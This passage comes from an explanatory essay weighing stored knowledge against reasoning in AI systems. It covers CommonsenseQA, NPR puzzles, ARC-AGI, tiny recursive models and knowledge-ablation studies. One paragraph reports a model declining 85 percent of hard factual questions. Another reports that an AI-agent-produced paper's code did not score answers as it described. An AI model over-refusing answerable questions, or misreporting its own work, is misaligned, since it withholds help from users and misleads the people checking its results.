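They therefore built a much simpler version, which gives each link a number between 0 and 1 and adds up the numbers along the links. Each number depends only on the type of link and the role of the concepts at its ends, such as whether they come from the question or the answer. They also tried a cruder version that counts how often each kind of link occurs and feeds the counts to a small network. All the systems in the table use the same language model, RoBERTa.

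| System | Accuracy on CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa alone | 68.7% |
| With KagNet, a graph network from 2019 | 69.0% |
| With MHGRN, a graph network from 2020 | 71.1% |
| With QA-GNN, the best earlier graph network | 73.4% |
| With plain counts of links | 74.1% |
| With the learned counter | 74.5% |

ConceptNet added almost six points, and the best way to use it was to count links. The learned counter has about 3,000 parameters, compared with 2.8 million in QA-GNN. It did best with only the concepts that appear in the question and answer, without neighboring concepts from the graph. The explicit knowledge helped this model by indicating roughly how closely, and in what way, an option was connected to the question, not by letting the program chain facts together as Lenat and Levesque had in mind.

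One reason to discount the gain is that Talmor and colleagues built the questions from ConceptNet, so it was sure to cover the subject. They gave workers a concept such as "river" and three others linked to it by the same relation, and the workers wrote questions that would tell the three apart. The workers then added two wrong options, one from ConceptNet and one they made up. A made-up option may also have no link in ConceptNet to the question, in which case counting links can eliminate it without any common sense.

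But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the counter helped just as much on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions that were not derived from ConceptNet. It raised RoBERTa's score there from 64.8 to 70.3 percent, and from 78.4 to 86.7 percent when the model also received relevant science text with each question. That put the system ahead of UnifiedQA, a language model about 30 times as large that uses no graph.

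On CommonsenseQA's official test, the larger model, UnifiedQA, scored 79.1 percent, RoBERTa with the counter 76.2, and RoBERTa alone 72.1. In 2021, a free database of everyday facts could therefore make up for part, and sometimes all, of a thirtyfold difference in model size.

A knowledge base helps bigger models less. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes KnowGPT, a system that selects relevant facts from a knowledge graph and adds them to a model's prompt. Its developers tested it on CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA with ConceptNet, and on medical exam questions with a medical graph. They reported an average improvement of 23.7 percent over ChatGPT and 2.9 percent over GPT-4. GPT-4 presumably gained less because it already held most of the facts the graph could supply. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the gain for current models on everyday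 questions is probably close to zero.

Explicit knowledge can also be built into training. In *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026), models learned which words are synonyms while also learning to predict the next word. This improved their answers to science questions, including those in OpenBookQA, but made no difference on three commonsense tests, one of them WinoGrande. The paper's explanation, which would largely apply to dictionaries too, is that common sense depends on unstated expectations about objects and situations, which synonyms do not capture.

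### Letting the model write the facts

The facts in a prompt can come from the language model itself instead of a database. In 2020 Vered Shwartz and colleagues introduced self-talk, in which a model asks itself questions, such as what a word in the problem means, and uses its answers to solve the problem. Self-talk improved on the plain models on four of six commonsense benchmarks and was competitive with systems that took their facts from external knowledge bases. But human judges often did not find the model's facts helpful, even when those facts had led to the right answer.

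Jiacheng Liu and colleagues developed the idea in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (2022). They showed GPT-3 a few examples of questions with useful facts, and it wrote several statements for each new question. When asked whether part of golf is trying to get a higher point total than others, for instance, it wrote that a golfer aims to finish in the fewest strokes. A model then answered the question once with each statement added, and the program kept the most confident answer. The method set new records on three commonsense benchmarks.

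If the same model writes the facts and answers the questions, the facts add nothing to its knowledge. The improvement comes from having a relevant fact in the input, much as the word "washing" would have helped the students who could not follow the passage about laundry. In Liu's experiments GPT-3 wrote the facts but another model often answered the questions, so some of the gain may come from GPT-3 containing more knowledge.

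In tests by Vendrow and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got seven of the 195 Winograd questions wrong. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base, got 16 wrong, even though the researchers asked it to think step by step. The questions call for no new facts, so the difference would have to come from method. That would count against the idea that only knowledge matters, but a gap of nine questions could just about be due to chance. Model size mattered at least as much. GPT-4o made ten mistakes, and the smaller GPT-4o mini made 27. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, made fewer mistakes than any of the reasoning models.

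### Was it knowledge?

Kocijan and colleagues concluded that people were wrong to think a program needs commonsense knowledge, and the ability to reason with it, to work out what a pronoun refers to. If they are right, systems without broad knowledge passed a test that was supposed to require it, which is evidence against the breadth hypothesis.

A good score proves less than researchers had hoped. In 2018 Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that simple word associations can answer 37 of the 273 questions. One asks what needs repairing after a tree falls through a roof, and people talk about repairing roofs far more than repairing trees. Kocijan and colleagues add that a model trained on pronoun questions may learn something it can apply only to pronouns. Models at the time that chose the right answer often could not pick out the right explanation for it.

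But the conclusion goes further than this evidence. The other 236 questions have no such easy association, and GPT-3 got 88 percent of the whole set right without special training on pronouns. It may have memorized some of the questions. For the rest, it has to choose the trophy when the word is "big" and the suitcase when it is "small", in sentences that are otherwise the same. The parameters that produce this difference carry information about sizes and containers. That information may be incomplete, and no one can read it directly from the parameters, but the 1987 definition covers any specific knowledge that a system can bring to bear, and Lenat and Feigenbaum allowed some of it to be in compiled form.

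On that reading, the training text supplied the knowledge. The successful systems were trained on far more text than anyone could write by hand, and they outperformed programs that reasoned explicitly from carefully chosen facts. This is evidence against Levesque's expectation that explicit knowledge was the most likely route, and against Lenat and Feigenbaum's belief that much of a system's knowledge has to be explicit. It is consistent with the claim that a system needs broad knowledge, but it doesn't prove it. The amount of training text and the number of parameters both grew from GPT-2 to GPT-3, so we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

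Checking a model's answers is still one clear use of explicit knowledge bases. ConceptNet's entries are separate statements that anyone can look up, so a researcher can compare the answers with them one by one. *Navigating Semantic Relations* (2025) uses ConceptNet this way, as the source of a commonsense test for language models.

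## Puzzles designed to need little knowledge

Some researchers have built tests that require as little knowledge as possible, unlike the commonsense benchmarks, which were designed to require broad knowledge. If performance comes mainly from knowledge, as the knowledge principle implies, language models trained on far more text than any person has read should do well on puzzles that call only for facts everybody knows, but for several years they did badly.

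### A weekly radio puzzle

Every Sunday the American network NPR sets its radio listeners a puzzle, usually wordplay, and gives them until Thursday to solve it. The show chooses puzzles that any adult who grew up in the United States can understand, and typically a few hundred people send in the right answer. Wu, Lucchetti and colleagues (2025), in *PhD Knowledge Not Required*, turned thirteen years of these challenges into a benchmark of 594 puzzles called ReasoningWeekly. They thought ordinary people could no longer check the tests that researchers were using on advanced models. GPQA, for example, consists of science questions written by specialists who had PhDs or were working towards them, and most people can't tell whether a model's reasoning about such a question makes sense.

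Wu and colleagues edited the transcripts by hand. They added whatever a listener at the time would have taken for granted, such as the year, and dropped puzzles with many valid answers, including one that had received 1,500 correct replies. The model receives only the text of the puzzle. A program marks the model's answer correct if it contains every phrase of the official solution, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

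One puzzle asks for a common greeting in another country whose letters you can rearrange to get the capital of a neighbouring country. You could solve it like this:

1. List some foreign greetings and where people use them: "hola" in Spain, "ciao" in Italy, "ni hao" in China.
2. Try "hola". The capitals of Spain's neighbours include Paris, Lisbon and Rabat, and none of them has four letters.
3. Try "ciao". Bern, the capital of Switzerland, has four letters, but they are the wrong ones.
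4. Try "ni hao", which has the letters A, H, I, N and O. China borders Vietnam, and the capital of Vietnam is Hanoi, which has the same five letters.

The solution depends on three well-known facts, and anyone who hears it can check it in seconds. The hard part is finding those facts among everything else you know. The benchmark as a whole needs far more facts, because its puzzles draw on geography, sport, films, politics and history, and nobody knows in advance which facts the next one will need. Wu and colleagues say that the benchmark tests recall of extensive general knowledge as well as reasoning, so it requires a lot of knowledge, though none of it specialist.

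They published these results in early 2025, and the models are now several generations old:

| Model | Writes out its reasoning first | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | Yes | 61% |
| OpenAI o3-mini (high effort) | Yes | 48% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking on | Yes | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 36% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off | No | 18% |
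| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 11% |

### Knowing the answer and finding it

Two comparisons in the table indicate that the gains came from reasoning. R1 solved more than three times as many puzzles as V3, the ordinary model on the same base. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 18 percent without extended thinking and 45 percent with it, although its parameters held the same facts both times. The makers of these models had mostly trained them to reason about mathematics and code, which have little in common with anagrams of capital cities. The models' reasoning therefore seems to be the kind of general method that can count against the principle's central claim.

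The gain was also larger on puzzles that take longer to solve. On the questions that NPR contestants answer live, usually in seconds, o3-mini scored 12 points higher than GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. On the weekly challenges, it scored 31 points higher.

GPT-4.5's score is evidence that knowledge helps with the radio puzzles. The model solved 30 percent without extended reasoning, nearly as many as R1 solved with it. OpenAI had hinted that GPT-4.5 was much larger than the other models in the test, and larger models generally hold more facts. Wu and colleagues also concluded that o1 had substantially better general knowledge than o3-mini and R1, because it was far ahead of them on the puzzles although all three did about equally well on GPQA's science questions.

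That conclusion does not fit well with another of their experiments. They took 242 puzzles on which R1 had given both right and wrong answers, and showed it one of each. It picked the right one 90 percent of the time. On 69 puzzles that o1 had solved and R1 never had, R1 picked o1's correct answer over a wrong one 96 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues took this to mean that the models had the knowledge they needed but failed to come up with the answer.

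Choosing between two answers is easier than checking one, because a wrong answer often breaks an obvious rule of the puzzle, such as the number of letters, and a model can then reject it without knowing anything about the right answer. But R1 scored 96 percent, and if it could recognise nearly all the answers that only o1 had found, it probably lacked few of the facts it needed. When the researchers gave R1 ten tries at each puzzle, it found the right answer at least once on 62 percent of them, about as many as o1 solved on average in a single try. With ten tries o1 would presumably have done better too, so its lead may still come partly from knowledge.

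R1's written reasoning shows how it failed. One puzzle asks for an eight-letter word of three syllables with an "i" in each syllable but no "i" sound. About 500 listeners sent in the answer, "daiquiri". The word surely appears many times in R1's training text, but R1 wrote that it had to give up, then offered "queueing", which it had already called a stretch. R1 wrote "I give up" on 142 of the puzzles. Giving the models more time helped only up to a point, because they eventually stopped producing new candidates and went back over the old ones.

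Some of the models had probably been trained on the transcripts, since NPR publishes them. Wu and colleagues compared scores on puzzles from before and after December 2024 and found no statistically significant difference. This is somewhat reassuring, but the later puzzles covered only a few months of broadcasts.

### Coloured grids

The AI researcher François Chollet tried to design puzzles that need almost none of the knowledge that the radio puzzles require. In 2019 he argued that intelligence is the ability to acquire new skills efficiently, and he published the puzzles, then called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, as a first attempt to measure it. They are now called ARC-AGI, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.

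Each ARC-AGI task shows a few pairs of grids, usually three. Every cell in a grid has one of ten values, which people see as colours. In a simple invented example, each input grid contains several shapes, and each output contains only the largest shape, turned red. The solver has to work out that rule from the pairs and then draw the output for a new input, with two attempts. The real tasks each follow a different rule, and people wrote all of them, so that nobody could prepare for any particular one. A solver should need only what psychologists call core knowledge, which includes the idea of an object, counting, and simple facts about shape such as inside and outside. Children typically have this knowledge before they are four. ARC-AGI is therefore close to a test of fluid intelligence.

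Two people scored 97 and 98 percent on the original private test, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a report on an annual prize competition for systems that solve the puzzles. Computer scores stayed below 20 percent until 2024, five years after the test came out, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Language models gained a great deal of knowledge about the world in those years, but this helped them very little on puzzles that a child has the concepts to solve.

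This is the clearest case against the idea that knowledge in general produces good performance, but a weaker one against Lenat and Feigenbaum's principle, which concerns specific knowledge. A model can be trained on all of Wikipedia and learn almost nothing about how patterns in small grids change. If Lenat and Feigenbaum are right, training on the right puzzles should improve a system a great deal, and even a small system might do well.

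### Networks with a few million parameters

Several researchers built such systems in 2025. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the best known, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which was trained from scratch without any text. TRM keeps a draft answer and a set of working numbers that serve as a scratchpad. A small network updates the scratchpad several times using the puzzle and the draft, then revises the draft using the scratchpad. It can repeat this cycle up to 16 times. TRM has 7 million parameters, and DeepSeek-R1 has almost 100,000 times as many. Most of the scores below come from Jolicoeur-Martineau's comparison. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of the same kind of puzzle, released in 2025.

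| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model, TRM's predecessor | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Undisclosed | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

The gap was wider on extremely hard Sudokus. After training on 1,000 of them, a version of TRM with 5 million parameters solved 87.4 percent of about 423,000 new ones, while DeepSeek-R1 solved none. The rules of Sudoku fit in a sentence or two and were certainly in R1's training data.

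TRM got a lot of knowledge from its training data, although it looks at first like a system that reasons well and knows almost nothing. For ARC-AGI-1 it trained on 800 tasks from the benchmark and 160 from a related collection. Jolicoeur-Martineau made 1,000 variants of each by swapping colours and by rotating, flipping and shifting the grids, which brought the total to nearly a million tasks. The public training tasks are also an unusually good curriculum, because Chollet and colleagues designed them to cover all the core knowledge that the rest of the benchmark needs.

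The training also includes the example pairs from the test puzzles, though not the answers the network has to produce. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes the same practice for a similar small model, which matched TRM after an hour and a half of training on one graphics card. This is a legitimate way to learn from the examples, which a person solving the puzzle also studies, but it means that the network has already trained on each puzzle's examples before the test. During training TRM also learns a separate code for every puzzle, a list of numbers that it receives along with the grid.

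Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested how much TRM depends on that code. The released version solved 40 percent of 400 puzzles with the right codes, and none when the same grids came with a blank or random code. They suggest that the code retrieves a stored procedure for that particular puzzle. They also found that repeatedly revising the answer contributed little once training was over, since 38.25 percent of answers were correct after the first step and 40.5 percent at the end. Taking the most common answer across 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle helped more. With only one copy, TRM's score fell to 29.25 percent.

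These findings apply to one released version, and the repeated revision may still matter while the network is learning. Even so, TRM fits the word "specific" in the knowledge principle rather well, since it does well only when it has knowledge of the puzzle it is solving. It counts against the idea that a large amount of knowledge is needed. Its skill is also narrow, like that of AlphaZero's networks, because the version that solves grids cannot solve Sudokus.

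CompressARC is a purer test, because it uses no training puzzles. Isaac Liao and Albert Gu start a new network with random parameters for each puzzle and train it on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. The training looks for the shortest description that accounts for the examples, on the theory that a short rule is probably the one the puzzle's designer had in mind. The only prior knowledge is in the network's design, which treats a rotated or recoloured puzzle as the same problem. CompressARC solved 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, which is impressive for 76,000 parameters but less than half of TRM's score.

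Case and Danger used no neural networks in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program, AlexNot, searches for a short program that turns each input into its output, guided by hand-written routines that recognise core-knowledge patterns. This is close to DENDRAL's design, in which a little expert knowledge narrowed a general generator. AlexNot scored 13.33 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, ahead of TRM, using about 30 seconds of processor time per task.

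Small networks have since improved. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) describes a simplified TRM that beat the original's published scores by 5.4 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.5 on ARC-AGI-2 with the same number of parameters. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a 76-million-parameter model, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

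### Where the large models stand

Large models have improved much faster. According to *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, which Chollet called "a genuine breakthrough". On ARC-AGI-2, the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 percent. In the 2026 results, released on December 4, Yi-Chia Chen's winning system scored 91.25 percent and three other teams passed 85. Competition systems have to run offline on modest hardware, so these scores do not come from the largest models.

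*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system of this kind that scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard. Several copies of an open language model with 176 billion parameters write and test programs that might turn the inputs into the outputs, and another step inspects the results and revises the answers. Programming is not part of core knowledge, and no ARC puzzle requires it, but a system that knows how to program can check its guesses. This is one advantage a model trained on the internet has over a network trained only on grids.

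The report on the 2025 competition gives a good measure of what method alone can add. The company Poetiq wrapped Google's Gemini 3 Pro in software that made it propose, check and improve its solutions. With no change to the model itself, the score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 31 to 54 percent, and the cost per task rose from 81 cents to $31.

Chollet and colleagues nevertheless argue that the reasoning of current AI systems depends on how well their training text covers the field. They found a sign of this in Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test gives the model grids of numbers and mentions neither ARC nor colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. It must have seen a good deal of ARC material in training. They think this exposure helps models solve the puzzles but could not say by how much, and a model can recognise the colour scheme without knowing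 the answers.

They also say that human reasoning is not bound to knowledge in the same way. This seems too strong given the research on chess players and readers, although people did solve the ARC puzzles without any training.

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, is harder to prepare for. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it is meant to test whether a system can explore. It consists of small turn-based games on a grid, with no instructions and no stated goal. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed on their first attempt, and 100 percent means matching them on every level. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report that the best official score rose from 0.51 percent in March to 7.78 percent in July, reached by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

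Scores then rose extremely fast, and much of the rise came from the software around the models. Under the official rules a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry from one move to the next. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the gain in its title to letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and condense it when it grew too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal's article give later models' best scores under both arrangements:

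| Model | Keeps only its own notes | Keeps its earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads under the official rules with 81.2 percent. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels.

Zeng and colleagues got an even larger effect from a procedure called Schema. The model must write a program that models the game, test the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and use the program to plan its moves. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 percent under the official rules and 95.35 percent with Schema. Zeng and colleagues reran the low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score, but that can explain only part of the gap.

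The parameters were the same in each of these comparisons, so the model's stored knowledge was too. A difference of 30 or 80 points must therefore come from how the system works and what it can remember. If "primarily" in the knowledge principle refers to knowledge a system has before it starts, these games are strong evidence against the principle.

A defender of the Knowledge Principle could reply that the system gains knowledge as it plays, and that the better arrangements let it keep what it has learned. That is a fair reading of the 1987 definition, and the way the systems play supports it. ARC Prize noticed that GPT-6 Astra wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules in a shorthand it had invented. Frieder's agents save confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files that they consult later in the game. These are explicit knowledge bases like those that Feigenbaum's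 engineers took months to write, except that each one covers a single game and the program writes it while it plays.

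## Experiments that separate stored knowledge from reasoning

Builders of expert systems could replace one set of rules with another, but they could not easily multiply a program's knowledge by ten or turn off its reasoning while keeping its knowledge. Researchers can come close to both with language models. Developers release the same design in several sizes, and the larger versions hold more facts. Many recent models can be set to write out their reasoning or answer immediately, using the same parameters. Researchers can also train a model further on one skill and compare it with the original, look for the training documents that contributed to an answer, or remove some of the information in the parameters and test which abilities get worse.

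These controls are imperfect. A bigger model has more room for skills as well as facts, and a model that answers immediately still does a lot of computing before it produces its first word.

### How many facts fit in a model

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked 201 models 1,400 factual questions. The questions have seven levels of difficulty, from facts that almost any model can recall to obscure ones, such as the founding years of minor museums and the research fields of rarely cited computer scientists. For questions about scientists, a model also has to name a paper, system or colleague, so it cannot get full marks by guessing the field.

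Facts like these take up space because nothing else implies them. One method of multiplication gives the product of any two numbers, so nobody needs to store every product, but no method gives the year in which a particular museum opened. A sensible guesser can rule out years before 1500 and after 2025, which leaves about 500. Picking out one of those years takes about nine bits of information, since nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish 512 possibilities. A model that answers such questions reliably must hold those bits in its parameters. Earlier studies put the capacity of language models at 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so storing one opening year takes between two and five parameters.

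Nine bits is a slight overestimate, because more museums date from the last two centuries than from the three before, which makes the year easier to guess. A larger problem is that the calculation gives only a minimum. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold over a billion founding years, far more than such models seem to store. Only measurement can show how much capacity a model uses to store a fact in practice.

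Li tested 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. On Li's fitted line, a model with 7 billion parameters gets about 38 percent right, one with 70 billion gets 54 percent, and one with 700 billion gets 69 percent. Size accounted for 91 percent of the variation in scores. The fit is this close partly because Li filtered the questions using six reference models of increasing size, dropping the roughly 15 percent that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. However, scores on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions that other researchers wrote, followed size almost as closely in the ten models that had published scores.

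Models seem to store the facts that their training text often states, which leaves out many facts about famous things. A famous bridge appears in thousands of documents, but few of them mention when it opened. Models could name 73 percent of the best-known institutions and places in the test, but gave the correct founding year for only 47 percent. For obscure ones, the figures were 30 and 26 percent.

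Li's most useful result is how scores on obscure facts changed over time. Other researchers had found that models' ability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months, a trend known as the Densing Law. If that applied to obscure facts, scores would have risen by about 1.3 points a month among models of the same size. The next table gives the rises Li found among open models, after adjusting for size.

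| Test | What it contains | Gain per month at the same size (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Li's questions | Facts, many of them obscure | 0.1 |
| SimpleQA | Short, hard factual questions | 0.03 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 0.8 |
| GPQA | Science questions at PhD level | 2.0 |

The first two gains are too small to distinguish from zero. New models therefore recall obscure facts no better than old models of the same size, although GPQA scores at a given size rise by about 24 points a year.

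The study's first version estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found that the code did not score answers as the paper described and that about 9 percent of the questions were ambiguous or wrong. Their corrections lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which they did not trust either. Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and later published a revised version with simpler scoring and cleaner questions. The size estimates for closed models are still too rough to be of much use, but the flat trend over time held up in every check Sturb and LawrenceC tried.

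Scores also depend on how often a model declines to answer. On one of the harder levels, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85 percent of the questions, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15 percent. The benchmark counts a refusal as wrong, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab's catalogue page *IKP*, so a cautious model can appear to know less than it does.

In the table, scores on difficult science questions rose quickly while recall did not improve. This would be strong evidence against the knowledge principle if "knowledge" meant only facts, but the 1987 definition also includes methods specific to a field, and newer models may have learned many more of those. They may also have learned more physics and chemistry without learning more about museums, since Li's questions cover few of the facts that GPQA requires. Some of the gain on GPQA could also come from its questions appearing in training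 text.

### Fast answers and slow ones

Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, tried to measure knowledge and reasoning separately in the same model. They had 15 models answer multiple-choice questions in a fast condition, replying with a single letter, and in a slow condition, reasoning at length first. They took accuracy in the fast condition as the measure of knowledge, and the difference in accuracy between the two conditions as the contribution of reasoning.

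That difference has two parts, because reasoning corrects some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. Meta's LLaMA 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, got 60.3 percent of the MMLU questions right in the fast condition. Reasoning corrected 40 percent of its wrong answers, which added 15.9 points, and spoiled 17.3 percent of its right ones, which cost 10.4 points. The net gain was about 5.4 points. Here are five of the 15 models:

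| Model | Fast | Slow | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1B | 35.1% | 35.1% | 29.4% | 52.6% |
| LLaMA 8B | 60.3% | 65.7% | 40.0% | 17.3% |
| LLaMA 70B | 81.1% | 82.4% | 38.1% | 7.2% |
| Qwen 32B | 79.5% | 81.1% | 33.9% | 6.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 77.7% | 85.6% | 54.6% | 5.5% |

Reasoning did not help the smallest model, because it changed more than half of that model's right answers to wrong ones. The benefit also varied by subject. Averaged over the 15 models, reasoning raised scores by 19 points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and 8.6 in chemistry, but lowered them by 1.4 points in history and 3 in political science. Yang and colleagues explain that a model usually misses a history question because it lacks the fact, which longer reasoning cannot supply.

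They conclude that making a model bigger helps its knowledge more than its reasoning. (The paper's closing section states the reverse, which must be a slip, since the numbers agree with the abstract.) From LLaMA 1B to LLaMA 70B, the fast score rose by 46 points, and the contribution of reasoning rose by about one point. But the method makes this result likely, because LLaMA 70B got only 19 percent of the questions wrong in the fast condition, which left far fewer errors for reasoning to correct. The fast score also reflects some reasoning, because picking the right letter in a mathematics question takes some calculation, even if the model writes none of it down.

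QwQ 32B is more informative, because Alibaba made it by training its Qwen model of the same size to reason. QwQ did slightly worse than Qwen when it answered immediately and 4.5 points better when it reasoned. This counts against Lenat and Feigenbaum's claim that knowledge is all there is. But the gain is modest, and the training may also have taught QwQ methods specific to mathematics and science.

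### Looking for knowledge inside the network

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each transforming the output of the one below. Yang and colleagues compared a model's internal activity in the fast and slow conditions and found it nearly the same in the lower layers and different in the higher ones. They inferred that models retrieve knowledge in the lower layers and reason in the higher ones. This separation would resemble the one between an expert system's knowledge base and its inference engine. But the two conditions also use different instructions, and an instruction to answer at length could by itself change activity in the higher layers, which are closest to the output.

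Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, looked for such a separation across many more tasks. They scored 16 models on 24 benchmarks, which they had sorted beforehand into those that mostly need recall and those that mostly need reasoning. They then examined one model, Qwen2.5-7B, layer by layer on all 24. One measure was sparsity, the share of a layer's values that are close to zero. In the lowest layers, sparsity varied a good deal between benchmarks, but the differences did not follow the line between recall and reasoning. The differences also shrank when the researchers added the word "Answer:" to the end of every question, so much of the apparent pattern depended on how each benchmark's questions ended.

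In another test, which worked better, the researchers trained a simple classifier to guess the right option from the model's internal state before the model had written anything. On two fact-based benchmarks, the classifier did well above chance in three different models. On two reasoning benchmarks, it did little better than chance in two of the models. This makes sense if a model already has the answer to a factual question when it finishes reading but still has to work out the answer to a reasoning question. The third model, Qwen, fits this pattern less well. The classifier beat chance by 18 points on one of the reasoning benchmarks, almost as much as the 22 points on one of the factual ones.

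Wang and colleagues also found that step-by-step prompting raised reasoning scores in 14 of the 16 models, but knowledge scores in only nine. Within a model family, knowledge scores rose more steadily with model size than reasoning scores did. Wang and colleagues make no causal claims because they observed the networks without altering them.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, did alter one. Their main model was OLMo-2 7B, which has public training text, so they could find passages that it had learned by heart. Their method relies on the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. It works roughly like this:

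1. They broke the weights in some of the layers down into many components, each a pattern spread across a whole table of weights.
2. They estimated how sharply the loss would rise, averaged over a large sample of text, if someone disturbed each component.
3. They deleted the components that mattered least on average.

Step 3 can remove memorised passages because each one depends very heavily on a few components, which differ from passage to passage. Averaged over millions of words, these components look unimportant, so Step 3 deletes them. It keeps the components that help with almost every text, because their average importance is high.

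Before the edit, the model recited nearly all the test passages word for word. Afterwards it recited 3.4 percent of the test passages from its training text and 16.1 percent of a set of famous quotations. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The table below shows how much of each ability it kept.

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
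| Factual questions with the relevant text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The model's logical reasoning barely declined, and on some tests it improved. Its recall of common facts, such as a country's largest city, also fell little, but its score on questions about companies' chief executives fell by 78 percent. This agrees with Li's finding that rare facts take the most resources to keep.

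Surprisingly, the edited model made mistakes in arithmetic. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same correct steps as the original, word for word, and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the sum as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues cannot tell whether the model had memorised its sums or had a precise mechanism for adding that few other tasks use.

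This is the best evidence here that a model's reasoning can survive the loss of many of its facts. It falls well short of showing that a model can reason without knowledge, because the edited model kept most common facts and all of its English, and several of the logic tests supply all the information needed to solve them. It also casts doubt on the simple view that knowledge is stored in the lower layers, because the three layers that the team edited were near the model's top, and removing components there damaged recall far more than logic.

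### Reasoning as a way of remembering

All of these studies treat recall as a step that comes before reasoning. Two papers from 2026 show that reasoning can be part of recall. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, all of which can answer with reasoning on or off. Each model got 2,000 factual questions, most of which need a single fact and no deduction, and up to 100 tries at each question to show whether it could find the right answer at all. Reasoning helped every model, and on one of the two question sets it nearly doubled the number of right answers Qwen3-32B found.

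Part of the benefit of reasoning did not depend on what the model wrote. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. On a single try, the model's accuracy rose from 20.6 to 26.2 percent on one set of questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on the other. Writing the sentence once helped less than repeating it, so the model was apparently using the extra words to do more computation. Accuracy fell when the filler was very long, and filler never matched the full benefit of real reasoning.

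The rest of the gain from reasoning came from recalling related facts. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked to name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, it answered incorrectly. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then extracted the facts from the reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the list to the model with reasoning off. It answered correctly. When given meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Across both question sets, a short list of related facts recovered most of the gain from reasoning.

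The facts a model recalls while reasoning can be false. On one set of questions, the model's final answer was right 71 percent of the time when all the facts in its reasoning were true, and 32 percent when at least one was false. Differences in question difficulty account for much of that gap, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

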